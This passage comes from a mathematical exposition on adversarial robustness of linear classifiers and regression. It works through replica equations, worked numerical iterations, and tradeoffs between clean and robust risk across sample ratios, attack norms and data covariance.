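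The other four equations contain the regulariser and the geometry of the data and the attack. They are easiest to read if Σ and S are diagonal, so that coordinate j has variance ω_j and the attack matrix has entry s_j there. Write ⟨·⟩ for an average over coordinates and Λ_j = λ + V̂ω_j + P̂s_j. Then

- m = m̂ ⟨ω_j² w⋆_j²/Λ_j⟩
- q = ⟨ω_j (m̂² ω_j² w⋆_j² + q̂ ω_j)/Λ_j²⟩
- V = ⟨ω_j/Λ_j⟩
- P = ⟨s_j (m̂² ω_j² w⋆_j² + q̂ ω_j)/Λ_j²⟩

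Behind these averages is a simple description of the trained weights. In the high-dimensional limit, each weight behaves like

w_j = (m̂ ω_j w⋆_j + √(q̂ ω_j) ζ_j)/Λ_j,

where ζ_j is standard Gaussian noise. The term with m̂ is what the student has learned about the teacher, the term with q̂ is noise from the finite training set, and Λ_j is the resistance to large weights. Averaging ω_j w_j² gives q, and averaging s_j w_j² gives P.

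If the test attack has the same matrix as the training attack, the attack ratio is ϰ = √(P/q). For a different test attack, we average w_j² using that attack's entries in place of s_j. This average requires no conjugate variable because the test attack is not used in training.

Setting ε_t = 0 makes P̂ zero, so P no longer affects anything else and the remaining six equations are those for ordinary training. For general ℓp attacks, P becomes the average of |w_j| to the power p′, where p′ is the exponent of the dual norm, and the equations still divide into the same two halves. Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) state that the solution is unique in that setting.

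### What P and P̂ do

The equation for P̂ also follows from the original training problem, without replicas. At the trained weights ŵ, the gradient of L is zero. Collecting the terms that come from the attack gives

λŵ + P̂Sŵ = Σᵢ (−gᵢ′) yᵢxᵢ/√d, with P̂ = ε_t/(d√P) × Σᵢ (−gᵢ′),

where gᵢ′ is the slope of the loss at the attacked margin of example i. The sum has n = αd terms, so

P̂ = α ε_t E[−g′]/√P,

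where the expectation is now an average over the training examples.

The left-hand side of the gradient equation is the gradient of an ordinary penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖² + (P̂/2)wᵀSw. The robustly trained student therefore also solves an ordinary training problem in which every margin is reduced by the fixed amount ε_t √P and an extra ridge penalty, (P̂/2)wᵀSw, is added in the attack's geometry. This is exact for every training set, provided P and P̂ take their values at the solution.

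λ is a free choice, but the strength P̂ rises with the training budget and the number of examples per weight, and falls when the training examples reach margins where the loss is nearly flat. If S is uneven across coordinates, so is the extra penalty. It shrinks the weights most where s_j is large compared with ω_j, that is, on coordinates that an attacker can change easily but that vary little in the data.

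Published versions of the equation for P̂ disagree. Tanner and colleagues print a prefactor of −ε_t/(2√P) in their main theorem and +ε_t/(2√P) in their appendix. The sign must be positive because −g′ is positive. The factor of ½ would be right for an extra penalty of P̂wᵀSw, but their equations for m, q, V and P correspond to half that penalty, so their stationarity conditions give ε_t/√P. Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) multiply by the dual exponent p′ where the same derivation requires dividing by it. Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) print three different prefactors, all of which grow with P when they should shrink. The computed curves agree with simulations, so these are probably misprints, but anyone who programs the equations should start from the stationarity condition.

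### One iteration in the isotropic case

Suppose all coordinates are independent with variance 1, the attack is Euclidean and the teacher's squared length is d. Then Σ and S are both the identity matrix, and P = q. The geometric half of the system reduces to

m = m̂/Λ, q = P = (m̂² + q̂)/Λ², V = 1/Λ, with Λ = λ + V̂ + P̂.

Λ cancels in the alignment, m/√q = m̂/√(m̂² + q̂), so the penalties λ and P̂ affect the student's direction only indirectly, by changing q and V, which in turn change the pulls on the training examples.

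One solves the system by iteration, starting from a guess for m, q, V and P. Each step calculates the four conjugates from the current values, then uses them to calculate new values of m, q, V and P, until the values stop changing. For example, for the hinge loss with α = 2, ε_t = 0.5, λ = 1 and no label noise, one can start from a student that has no overlap with the teacher (m = 0) and set q = P = V = 1.

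With these values, the attack lowers every margin by 0.5, and the fresh margins u are standard Gaussian. As in the hinge example above, the pull is 1 for u below 0.5, falls in a straight line to 0 at u = 1.5, and is 0 beyond that. Gaussian integrals give E[h] = 0.832 and E[h²] = 0.791. The slope h′ is −1 for the 24.2 per cent of margins between 0.5 and 1.5, and zero elsewhere. Because m = 0, E₀ is the same average as E. The conjugates are therefore

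- m̂ = 2 × 0.798 × 0.832 = 1.327
- q̂ = 2 × 0.791 = 1.582
- V̂ = 2 × 0.242 = 0.483
- P̂ = 2 × 0.5 × 0.832/1 = 0.832

This makes Λ = 1 + 0.483 + 0.832 = 2.315. The new values are m = 1.327/2.315 = 0.573, q = P = (1.327² + 1.582)/2.315² = 0.624 and V = 1/2.315 = 0.432. After a single step, the alignment has gone from 0 to 0.73. Further steps change the values much less:

| | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | Solution |
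|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| q = P | 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| V | 1 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| P̂ | – | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Clean error | 50% | 24% | 22% | 22% |

Only the last column is a prediction about a trained student, because the earlier columns are intermediate stages of solving the equations. Under a test attack with ε_g = 0.5, the solution has a robust error of 46 per cent.

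At the solution, the attack lowers every margin by 0.5 × √0.55 = 0.37, and the total ridge strength is λ + P̂ = 2.20 instead of 1. For the hinge loss, the margin shift also acts as a stronger ridge penalty. Since max(1.37 − t, 0) equals 1.37 × max(1 − t/1.37, 0), dividing the weights by 1.37 turns the problem into ordinary hinge training with a ridge strength of 1.37 × 2.20, or about 3.0. In this example, robust training with λ = 1 and ordinary training with λ of about 3.0 produce weights with the same direction, and so the same clean and robust errors.

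The logistic loss has no such rescaling, so the shift has its own effect. In isotropic examples, Tanner and colleagues found that the clean error still depended on the training budget, even with the best λ for each budget.

Other losses and unequal coordinates require numerical integration, but the procedure is the same. Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) speed up convergence by mixing each new value with the previous one (damping). They stop when no order parameter changes by more than 10⁻⁵ between iterations. An outer loop searches for the best λ and training budget. Each run took at most a day of processor time on a desktop computer.

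### Convexity and the unproved steps

Replica symmetry can fail when the energy has many separate valleys of similar depth. Two copies of the system may then be in the same valley or in different ones, so no single number q describes their overlap. Physicists need more complicated assumptions for such systems, which include many spin glasses.

For any fixed perturbation, the loss on an example is convex in the weights, so its maximum over perturbations is also convex. The ridge penalty makes the total training loss strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimiser, and at low temperature all replicas concentrate around it.

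A theorem also supports this picture at finite temperature. If L is convex, the Gibbs distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz (2020), in *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures*, proved that overlaps between copies settle to fixed values for a wide class of such distributions. For a given data set, the variance of the overlap between two copies is at most 2/(dκ), where κ is a lower bound on the downward curvature of the log-density. A ridge penalty guarantees a curvature of at least βλ, so at β = λ = 1 and d = 10,000, the standard deviation of the overlap is at most about 0.014.

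Barbier and colleagues also showed that the overlap settles to the same value for different data sets if the free energy fluctuates little. They assume bounded weights and statistically interchangeable coordinates, but in the model of Tanner and colleagues, the weights are unbounded and the coordinates may have different variances. The theorem therefore makes replica symmetry plausible in that model but doesn't prove it.

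Convexity does not justify the way the calculation takes r to zero. The formula is derived for whole numbers of copies and then used for r near zero, but the values of E[Zʳ] at whole numbers do not always determine E[log Z]. When log Z is Gaussian, as in the illustration, other distributions of Z have the same averages of Z, Z², Z³ and all higher whole powers but a different average of log Z.

Another gap is the order of the limits. The replica identity requires taking r to zero at fixed dimension d, and then d to infinity. The calculation takes d to infinity first, to keep only the stationary point of Φ, and does not show that both orders give the same result.

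These gaps are in the derivation, not in the equations themselves. Tanner and colleagues also derive the equations by analyzing a message-passing algorithm. Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) extend the model to inputs with extra features. They call their replica derivation heuristic and use it to check a proof based on Gordon's comparison theorem.

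## Linear regression: the tradeoff between clean and robust risk

Javanmard and colleagues showed in 2020 that the clean and robust risks of linear regression conflict under a Euclidean attack on independent coordinates of equal variance, even with unlimited data. They used Gordon's comparison theorem, not replicas, to calculate both risks for robustly trained students at every sample ratio. For a classifier in this setting, a single direction minimizes both clean and robust error.

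### The two risks of a given student

The label is again w⋆·x plus Gaussian noise. If the coordinates of x are independent with variance 1, then ρ = ‖w⋆‖²/d, m = w⋆·w/d and q = ‖w‖²/d. Let σ² be the noise variance divided by d. The student's residual, y − w·x, is Gaussian with mean 0. Its variance divided by d is the clean risk:

R = σ² + ‖w − w⋆‖²/d = σ² + ρ − 2m + q.

To find the robust risk under a Euclidean attack, we expand the worst-case squared error (|residual| + ε_g‖w‖)², average it and divide by d. The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so

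R_rob = R + 2√(2/π) ε_g √(qR) + ε_g² q.

The last term is the error the attack would cause if the student had no residuals. The middle term arises because the error is squared, so a given shift adds more error when the residual is already large. Both formulas are exact for a fixed student in any dimension.

### The best achievable curve

All students with the same clean risk are the same distance from the teacher w⋆. Among them, the robust risk depends only on the student's length, and shorter students have lower robust risk. The shortest lies on the line segment from w⋆ to the origin, so the best students are shrunken copies of the teacher, w = c w⋆ with c between 0 and 1.

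Javanmard and colleagues reach the same result by minimising λR + R_rob, where λ is the importance of clean risk relative to robust risk. Their solution is c = 1/(1 + γ), with

γ = (ε_g² + √(2/π) ε_g A)/(1 + λ + √(2/π) ε_g/A) and A = √(R/q).

Since A depends on c, one has to solve the two equations together, for example by iteration.

In the main example, signal and noise are equally strong (ρ = σ² = 1) and ε_g = 0.5. The vector c w⋆ then has clean risk 1 + (1 − c)² and size q = c².

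| c | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.3 | 1.49 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The robust risk is lowest at c ≈ 0.52. Values of c between 0.52 and 1 give the best achievable tradeoffs between clean and robust risk, and shrinking the teacher further raises both. The choice c = 0.7 is best when clean risk has about 0.7 times the weight of robust risk.

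A little shrinkage lowers the robust risk much more than it raises the clean risk. Shrinking the teacher by 10 per cent adds 0.01 to the clean risk and lowers the robust risk by 0.11. Going from c = 0.7 to c = 0.52 adds 0.14 to the clean risk and lowers the robust risk by only 0.04. The clean risk grows with the square of the shrinkage, whereas the robust risk at first falls in proportion to it.

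### Why unlimited data does not remove the conflict

With unlimited data, ordinary least squares recovers the teacher exactly, and its robust risk is 2.05. The student with c = 0.52 has a lower robust risk although it contains no extra information about the teacher.

In regression, this shrinkage reduces the attacker's shift but makes the predictions systematically too small, because the labels have a fixed scale. It would not change a classifier's errors, which depend only on the direction of the weights.

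The conflict also depends on the label noise. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study the robust risk with the noise left out. For a shrunken teacher in the isotropic case, it is

ρ[(1 − c)² + 2√(2/π) ε_g c(1 − c) + ε_g² c²].

For budgets up to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, this expression is smallest at c = 1, so the teacher has both the lowest clean risk and the lowest robust risk. At ε_g = 1 the minimum is at c = 0.5, and for budgets of about 1.25 or more it is at c = 0, where the model predicts zero for every input.

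A noiseless teacher has no residuals, so the middle term of its robust risk is zero. Any shrinkage increases that term in proportion to the amount of shrinkage, and under a weak attack this increase outweighs the reduction in risk from the shorter weight vector. With noise, the typical residual already has size σ, and a little shrinkage barely increases it. Some shrinkage therefore lowers the robust risk at every positive budget, though only slightly when there is little noise. At σ = 0.1, ρ = 1 and ε_g = 0.5, the best choice is c = 0.93, which lowers the robust risk only from 0.34 to 0.32.

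### Students trained on finite data

A robustly trained student minimises

Σᵢ (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε_t‖w‖)².

Javanmard and colleagues proved that as n and d grow at a fixed ratio α = n/d, the student's length and its distance from the teacher, both divided by √d, converge to fixed values. A minimax problem in five scalar variables determines these values. The theorem holds for every positive training budget ε_t. For ε_t = 0 it holds only when α > 1, because least squares has infinitely many solutions when there are fewer examples than weights.

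The single-example description from the replica calculation leads to the same limits in a more readable form. In the limit, each weight of the student behaves like

w_j = c w⋆_j + √Q ζ_j,

where ζ_j is standard Gaussian noise. The student is a shrunken teacher plus estimation noise of variance Q, so R = σ² + (1 − c)²ρ + Q and q = c²ρ + Q.

To find c and Q, let u be the residual an example would have if we left it out of training, divided by √d. Training on the example reduces the size of this residual to

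|v| = max(|u| − V ε_t√q, 0)/(1 + V),

where v has the same sign as u and V again measures how easily training moves a prediction. With the pull h(u) = (u − v)/V, the remaining equations are

- V̂ = α E[h′(u)], q̂ = α E[h(u)²] and P̂ = α ε_t E[|v| + ε_t√q]/√q,
- V = 1/(V̂ + P̂), c = V V̂ and Q = V² q̂,

where E averages over a Gaussian u with mean 0 and variance R.

The formula for |v| shows that robust training exactly fits the examples with |u| below V ε_t√q. Ordinary least squares with more examples than weights exactly fits essentially none.

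The table gives the solutions for ρ = σ² = 1 and a test budget of 0.5. For α = 0.5, "ordinary" means the shortest weight vector that fits all the training data, which is also the limit of robust training as the training budget goes to zero.

| Sample ratio α | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: robust | ε_t = 0.5: clean | ε_t = 0.5: robust | Lowest clean risk over all ε_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 4.42 | 2.40 | 4.20 | 1.79 (ε_t ≈ 1.35) |
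| 2 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 1.42 | 2.31 | 1.42 (ε_t ≈ 0.5) |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.28 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 1.10 (ε_t ≈ 0.12) |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.23 | 1.76 | 1.00 (ε_t = 0) |

Robust training with a budget of 0.5 lowers the robust risk in every row. It lowers the clean risk for α = 0.5 and α = 2, but raises it for α = 10 and for unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the same pattern in neural networks, and a similar one appears in classifiers.

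When data are scarce, estimation noise makes the student's weight vector too long. At α = 2, the least-squares student has q = 2, twice the teacher's value. Shrinking the vector removes both noise and signal, but up to a point the reduction in noise outweighs the loss of signal, so clean and robust risk fall together. At α = 2, this continues until the training budget reaches about 0.5, after which greater robustness comes with higher clean risk. At α = 10, there is much less noise to remove, so the tradeoff starts at a much smaller budget.

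A student can have a lower risk than ordinary training gives and still do worse than predicting zero for every input, which gives clean and robust risks of 2.00. At α = 0.5, both students in the table do worse than this baseline on both measures. At α = 2, the robustly trained student beats the baseline on clean risk but not on robust risk. With so few examples, the student needs a training budget larger than that of the attack it will face.

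Javanmard and colleagues plot robust risk against clean risk as the training budget varies, with one curve for each sample ratio. The curves approach the best achievable curve as α grows, and Javanmard and colleagues prove that every point on that curve is the limit for some training budget. With unlimited data and ρ = σ² = 1, for example, a training budget of 0.33 produces the student with c = 0.7. They also train students by gradient descent in 1,000 dimensions, and the resulting risks are close to the predicted curves.

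### Small and large training budgets

For more examples than weights, Javanmard and colleagues also give an explicit formula for small training budgets:

R ≈ σ²α/(α − 1) − 2√(2/π) × σ³α^(3/2)/((α − 1)²√(σ² + ρ(α − 1))) × ε_t.

The last line of their proof omits the factor 2, but the formula as they state it is correct, and the equations above reproduce it. For ρ = σ² = 1 it simplifies to

R ≈ α/(α − 1) − 1.60 α/(α − 1)² × ε_t.

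The coefficient of ε_t is −3.2 at α = 2 and −0.20 at α = 10. It is negative at every finite α, so with noisy labels a small enough training budget always lowers the clean risk. The amount of data affects the budget at which this benefit runs out. At α = 10, the clean risk falls from 1.111 to a minimum of about 1.099 near ε_t = 0.12. It is rising again at 0.15, the reported start of the harm, and passes its starting value at about 0.23.

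With fewer examples than weights, a small training budget has almost no effect. The student still fits nearly all the training data exactly and stays close to the shortest vector that does so. At α = 0.5, the clean risk stays near 2.50 until ε_t reaches about 0.3, then falls to 1.79 near ε_t = 1.35, so robust training needs a large budget to be useful in this case.

A large enough budget ε_t sets all the weights to zero. The minimum is at w = 0 when ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ is at most ε_t Σᵢ|yᵢ|. In the high-dimensional limit with ρ = σ² = 1, this condition becomes ε_t ≥ 0.886√(1 + 2/α), so the threshold is 1.98 at α = 0.5 and 0.97 at α = 10.

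### Double descent

Double descent is a pattern in which the clean risk first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises to a peak, and then falls a second time. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, where the model first has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. In linear regression without an attack, the threshold is at α = 1. The clean risk is σ²α/(α − 1) for larger α and

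σ² + ρ(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α)

for smaller α, and both expressions diverge at α = 1.

Javanmard and colleagues found that double descent persists under robust training but the peak moves. At small budgets it stays near d/n = 1, and at larger budgets it shifts towards more parameters per example. The equations above give these clean risks for ρ = σ² = 1:

| Parameters per example, d/n | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 4 |
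|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.11 | 2.00 | infinite | 2.90 | 2.50 | 2.08 |
| Robust training, ε_t = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.88 | 2.47 | 2.40 | 2.08 |

At d/n = 1, the only vector that fits all the data exactly is enormously long. Robust training penalises length, so its student fits just 27 per cent of the examples exactly and avoids the explosion. With more parameters, shorter vectors can fit the data. The student fits 72 per cent of the examples exactly at d/n = 1.67, close to the new peak, and over 99 per cent at d/n = 4, where it is almost identical to the student from ordinary training and has nearly the same risk.

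The second descent doesn't lead to a good model here. As d/n grows, the clean risk approaches 2, the risk of predicting zero. The lowest clean risks are before the peak, where examples outnumber parameters.

### Other attacks and unequal variances

The exact results of Javanmard and colleagues cover Euclidean attacks on independent coordinates of equal variance. For a covariance matrix Σ and an attack with dual norm D, the risks of a fixed student have the same form as before. Without dividing by d, and with s² for the noise variance, they are

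R = s² + (w − w⋆)ᵀΣ(w − w⋆),

R_rob = R + 2√(2/π) ε_g D(w)√R + ε_g² D(w)².

The data determine how much clean risk rises when the student's weights move away from the teacher's, and the attack determines how much keeping a weight increases the student's vulnerability. An accurate student can be far from robust if it keeps a weight that makes it much more vulnerable, even though dropping that weight would barely raise clean risk.

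Scetbon and Dohmatob work out when this happens with unlimited data and no label noise. Under a Euclidean attack, the teacher has the lowest robust risk exactly as long as

ε_g ≤ √(2/π) ‖w⋆‖/√(w⋆ᵀΣ⁻¹w⋆).

This threshold is 0.80 when all variances are 1. It drops to 0.11 if half the coordinates have variance 0.01 instead and the teacher's weights are all equal. As in classification, the weights worth shrinking are those on the low-variance coordinates.

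Early-stopped gradient descent from zero handles this case well. After time t, its weight on a coordinate with variance ω_j is (1 − e^(−tω_j))w⋆_j, so gradient descent learns the low-variance coordinates last. Scetbon and Dohmatob proved that some stopping time always gives a robust risk within a factor of 1.69 of the lowest possible. If all variances are equal, the best stopping time achieves the lowest robust risk exactly, because gradient descent then passes through every shrunken copy of the teacher.

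Early stopping can fail badly when the attacker can move some coordinates further than others but the data vary equally in all of them. One counterexample has two coordinates of variance 1 and a teacher with weights 1/√M and 1. An attacker with budget ε can move the first coordinate by up to ε√M but the second by only ε/√M. For M = 100 and a budget of 1, the attacker can move the first coordinate by 10, although its weight is only 0.1. Setting that weight to zero gives a robust risk of about 0.04. Gradient descent shrinks both weights by the same factor and reaches a robust risk of 0.91 at best. The ratio between the two risks grows without limit as M increases. Rescaling the coordinates to match the attack before training restores the guarantee.

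Shrinking all weights by a common factor is also far from optimal under an ℓ∞ attack when the teacher has a few large weights and many small ones, although it works well if the weights are of similar size. For uncorrelated coordinates, Scetbon and Dohmatob show that a different kind of shrinkage gives a student whose robust risk is within about 11 per cent of the minimum. They move each of the teacher's weights towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to the coordinate's variance, and set the weight to zero if it is smaller than that amount.

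### A phase transition in the teacher's smoothness

In *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024) include label noise and ask how robust a student can be if its clean risk must stay close to the teacher's. Their answers hold for any norm and covariance, but only up to constant factors, and do not involve the sample size.

The main example is a Euclidean attack on data whose kth coordinate has variance k^(−a), with a > 1. The teacher's squared weight on that coordinate is k^(−b), so a larger b concentrates the teacher more on the high-variance coordinates. The signal, Σₖ k^(−a−b), stays finite as the dimension grows, but the teacher's squared length, Σₖ k^(−b), does so only if b > 1.

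A phase transition therefore occurs at b = 1. When b > 1, the teacher's robust risk is of the same order as the lowest possible. When b ≤ 1, the teacher's length grows without limit, and any fixed attack budget, however small, eventually makes its robust risk arbitrarily large. A robust student still exists in this case, because the student can drop most of the low-variance coordinates with little increase in clean risk.

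For example, with a = 2, d = 10,000, no noise and a budget of 0.1, the teacher's robust risk is 0.016 when b = 2 and 1.99 when b = 0.5. When b = 0.5, a student fitted with a ridge penalty of strength 0.01 has a robust risk of about 0.10.

The theory also gives the price of accuracy below the transition. Suppose the student's clean risk may exceed the teacher's by at most a fraction η² of the signal. For b < 1, the lowest robust risk is then of order

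s² + η² + ε_g² η^(−2φ), with φ = (1 − b)/(a + b − 1).

For a = 2 and b = 0.5, φ is 1/3. At a budget of 0.1, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the last term from about 0.05 to about 0.2.

ℓ∞ attacks can make the teacher fragile even if all variances are equal. Dohmatob and Scetbon take w⋆ₖ = 1/k, for which the sum of squared weights is finite but the sum of absolute weights grows like log d. In a million dimensions without noise, an attack that changes each coordinate by at most 0.07 gives the teacher a robust risk of 1.01. Keeping only the 50 largest weights reduces it to about 0.19.

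In simulations with up to 10,000 dimensions, the risks followed the predicted pattern. Dohmatob and Scetbon also applied the theory to kernel regression, which is linear regression on a large fixed set of nonlinear features. From published measurements on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images, they calculated b ≈ 0.04 and b ≈ 0.16. Both values are far below 1, so the theory predicts an unavoidable tradeoff for both data sets if the features behave like Gaussian variables.

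## How the amount of data decides whether robust training helps a classifier

In linear regression, robust training lowers the robust risk and raises the clean risk even with unlimited data. But in classification, if all coordinates have the same variance and the attack is bounded in Euclidean norm, robust and ordinary training reach the same errors once there are enough examples. With fewer examples their errors differ, and the better choice depends on both the attack and the sample ratio α.

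### Plentiful data

Tanner and colleagues prove this convergence for data with a single type of feature, where the covariance and both attack matrices are multiples of the identity. Their Proposition 4.1 compares a student trained with budget ε_t to one trained ordinarily. Once α is large enough, their clean errors differ by at most M₂/α and their robust errors by at most M₁/α, for some constants M₁ and M₂. The proof uses a large-α expansion of the self-consistent equations, which they derived from message passing.

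The formula for the trained weights shows why. In the isotropic case, w_j is proportional to m̂w⋆_j + √q̂ ζ_j, and both m̂ and q̂ grow in proportion to α. The signal therefore grows like α and the noise only like √α. For a teacher of squared length d, the squared angle between student and teacher is approximately C/α, with

C = π(1 + τ²) E[h²]/(2 E₀[h]²),

where the pull h and the averages E and E₀ are those of the self-consistent equations. The training budget changes C and the length of the student. The length has no effect on a classifier's errors, and C/α goes to zero.

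For the hinge loss with label noise τ = 0.5, the clean error is about 0.148 + C/(πα), where C is 1.03 under ordinary training and 1.66 under robust training with ε_t = 0.5. At 100 examples per weight (α = 100), the clean error is 15.1 per cent with ordinary training and 15.3 per cent with robust training. Against a test attack of 0.5, the robust errors are 41.0 and 41.1 per cent. Robust training is slightly worse on both measures, but the differences shrink to about 0.02 percentage points or less at 1,000 examples per weight.

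The proposition requires label noise and a training budget ε_t small enough that training returns a nonzero weight vector. Without label noise, the clean error is the angle divided by π, so the gap between the clean errors shrinks as 1/√α instead of 1/α. If ε_t exceeds √(2/(π(1 + τ²)) + 1/α), the attack term outweighs the average margin of every possible weight vector, and training returns w = 0. With τ = 0.5 and unlimited data, this threshold is 0.71.

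### Why regression keeps its tradeoff

Tanner and colleagues add that their proposition covers the setting of the 2020 regression paper by Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani. It covers that paper's geometry but not its risks. The geometry is a Euclidean attack on independent coordinates of equal variance. In regression, the gap between the robust risks of ordinary and robust regression does not close even with unlimited data.

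Both regression students then point in the teacher's direction, as the proposition would suggest, and differ only in length. If they were used only to predict the sign of the label, their errors would be identical.

### The error that more data cannot remove

Tanner and colleagues show that as the amount of data grows, the robust error converges to a constant, which is zero only if there is neither label noise nor an attack. Even a perfectly aligned student still has boundary error, which was 38.3 per cent in the noiseless example with a test budget of 0.5.

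The robust error also levels off long before the clean error does. In the same example, a student 8° away from the teacher still misclassifies 4.4 per cent of unperturbed inputs, but its robust error is within 0.001 percentage points of the teacher's, because the attacker can make even the teacher misclassify nearly all of those inputs.

### Unlimited data under an ℓ∞ attack

The proposition does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks. The Gaussian mixture model with class centres μ and −μ and independent coordinates of variance 1 gives a simple example. A linear classifier w then has the robust error

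Φ(−(w·μ − ε_g D(w))/‖w‖).

With unlimited data and no penalty, robust training finds the direction that maximises (w·μ − ε_t D(w))/‖w‖, because for a fixed ‖w‖ the average loss falls as w·μ − ε_t D(w) rises. A training budget equal to the test budget therefore gives the lowest robust error possible for a linear classifier.

Under a Euclidean attack, this direction is μ at every budget. Under an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε_t/√d, robust training moves each coordinate of μ towards zero by ε_t/√d, and sets coordinates with magnitude below ε_t/√d to zero. The next table gives the resulting errors when μ has length 1 and Gaussian coordinates, and the test attack has ε_g = 0.5.

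| ℓ∞ training budget ε_t | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 27.4% |
| 0.5 | 17.0% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 20.7% | 27.3% |

Robust training with a perturbation budget that matches the attack's lowers robust error by 1.5 points but raises clean error by 1.1 points. Doubling the training budget removes nearly all of the improvement in robust error and raises clean error by another 3.7 points.

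Taheri and colleagues compare the robust error of robustly trained students with the Bayes robust error, the lowest achievable when the distribution is known. For Euclidean attacks on this mixture, they use Gordon's theorem to prove that the students' robust error converges to the Bayes robust error as α goes to infinity, for any training and test budgets between 0 and 1. For ℓ∞ attacks, the robust error they compute approaches the Bayes robust error as α grows.

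### Moderate data and Euclidean attacks

With less data, one has to ask whether the student can fit the whole training set. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, study the Gaussian mixture without a penalty on the weights, again by Gordon's theorem. They define a training set as robustly separable if some linear classifier gets every example right even after the worst perturbation within the training budget. In the high-dimensional limit, this is almost certain below a threshold α⋆ and almost impossible above it. For a Euclidean attack and a μ of length 1, their formula for the threshold amounts to

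1/α⋆ = min over k of E[max(G + ε_t − k, 0)²]/(1 − k²),

where G is a standard Gaussian variable and k runs over possible alignments with μ. The threshold is 3.7 examples per weight for ordinary training, 1.5 for ε_t = 0.5 and 0.7 for ε_t = 1.

Below the threshold, the training loss can come arbitrarily close to zero, and the weights grow without limit during gradient descent. Their direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest training margin at a fixed weight length. A Euclidean attack subtracts the same amount, ε_t, from every margin at that length, so it does not change which direction is best. Robust training therefore affects neither clean nor robust error.

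Above the threshold, robust training lowers both clean and robust error. The table gives the solutions for the hinge loss, a μ of length 1 and a test budget of 0.5.

| Sample ratio α | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: robust | ε_t = 0.5: clean | ε_t = 0.5: robust | Clean error near the largest usable ε_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.0% | 51.3% | 32.0% | 51.3% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 46.9% | 24.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
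| 10 | 19.1% | 35.4% | 17.6% | 33.3% | 17.0% |
| unlimited | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.9% |

Robust training with ε_t = 0.5 has no effect at α = 0.5, where the data remain robustly separable up to a budget of 1.29. It helps most at α = 2, less at α = 10, and not at all with unlimited data.

The benefit comes from spreading the work of training over more examples. In this model, the alignment with μ is

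ϑ = 1/√(1 + R/α), with R = E[h²]/E[h]².

R reaches its minimum of 1 when every example pulls equally hard on the weights. In ordinary hinge training at α = 10, only 36 per cent of fresh margins are small enough to produce a pull. A training budget of 0.5 raises that share to 67 per cent. As the budget approaches √(1 + 1/α), the weights shrink towards zero and all the pulls become equal. The student's weights then point along the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, which is the natural estimate of μ. At still larger budgets, training returns w = 0.

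Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that clean accuracy keeps rising as the Euclidean budget grows, at every sample ratio they plot above the threshold. They contrast this with regression, where the improvement eventually reverses. Their simulations in 400 dimensions, with 100 trials per point, match the theory closely. Robust accuracy falls in their plots as the budget grows, but they use the same budget for training and testing, so the fall reflects a stronger attack rather than a worse classifier.

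Equal pulls are not ideal in every data model. When a noisy teacher generates the labels, the constant C above is small if the pulls come mainly from inputs near the boundary, which are the most informative about the teacher's direction. With τ = 0.5 and a budget close to the largest usable one, robust training changes from slightly helpful to slightly harmful as data accumulate, although the attack and the teacher stay the same. Its clean error is 36.8 per cent at α = 0.5, compared with 37.0 per cent for ordinary training without a penalty, and 15.4 per cent at α = 100, compared with 15.1 per cent.

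### Moderate data and ℓ∞ attacks

The ℓ∞ norm also changes the results below the threshold, because subtracting ε_t D(w) now favours weight vectors with a small sum of absolute values, which makes the direction depend on the budget. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that robust training raises the clean error as long as the data are robustly separable. Once the budget is large enough to end separability, the clean error starts to fall, and at a still larger budget it rises again. The budget at which it rises again depends on α. At α = 0.5 the data stay separable over the whole range of budgets they plot, so robust training only raises the clean error in that range. ℓ1 attacks produce a similar pattern.

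Taheri and colleagues vary the sample ratio for the same mixture and norm, using the hinge loss and a very small ridge penalty. When examples are very scarce, the clean error is the same for every training budget. With more data, robust training lowers the clean error, but with a great deal of data it raises it. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same progression in neural networks.

Robust training has no effect at very small α, which is compatible with the harm that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi report. A student with few examples and many weights can classify every training example with a margin of about 1/√α, in units of the length of the student's weight vector. An attack of fixed size shifts the margin by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible relative to the margin as α goes to zero.

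For robust error, Taheri and colleagues find that the best training budget is typically larger than the test budget and falls as α grows. With unlimited data, it equals the test budget (see the table for that case). Training against a stronger attack than the expected one therefore helps mainly when data is scarce, because the attack term then also acts as a regulariser.

### Attacks along the signal

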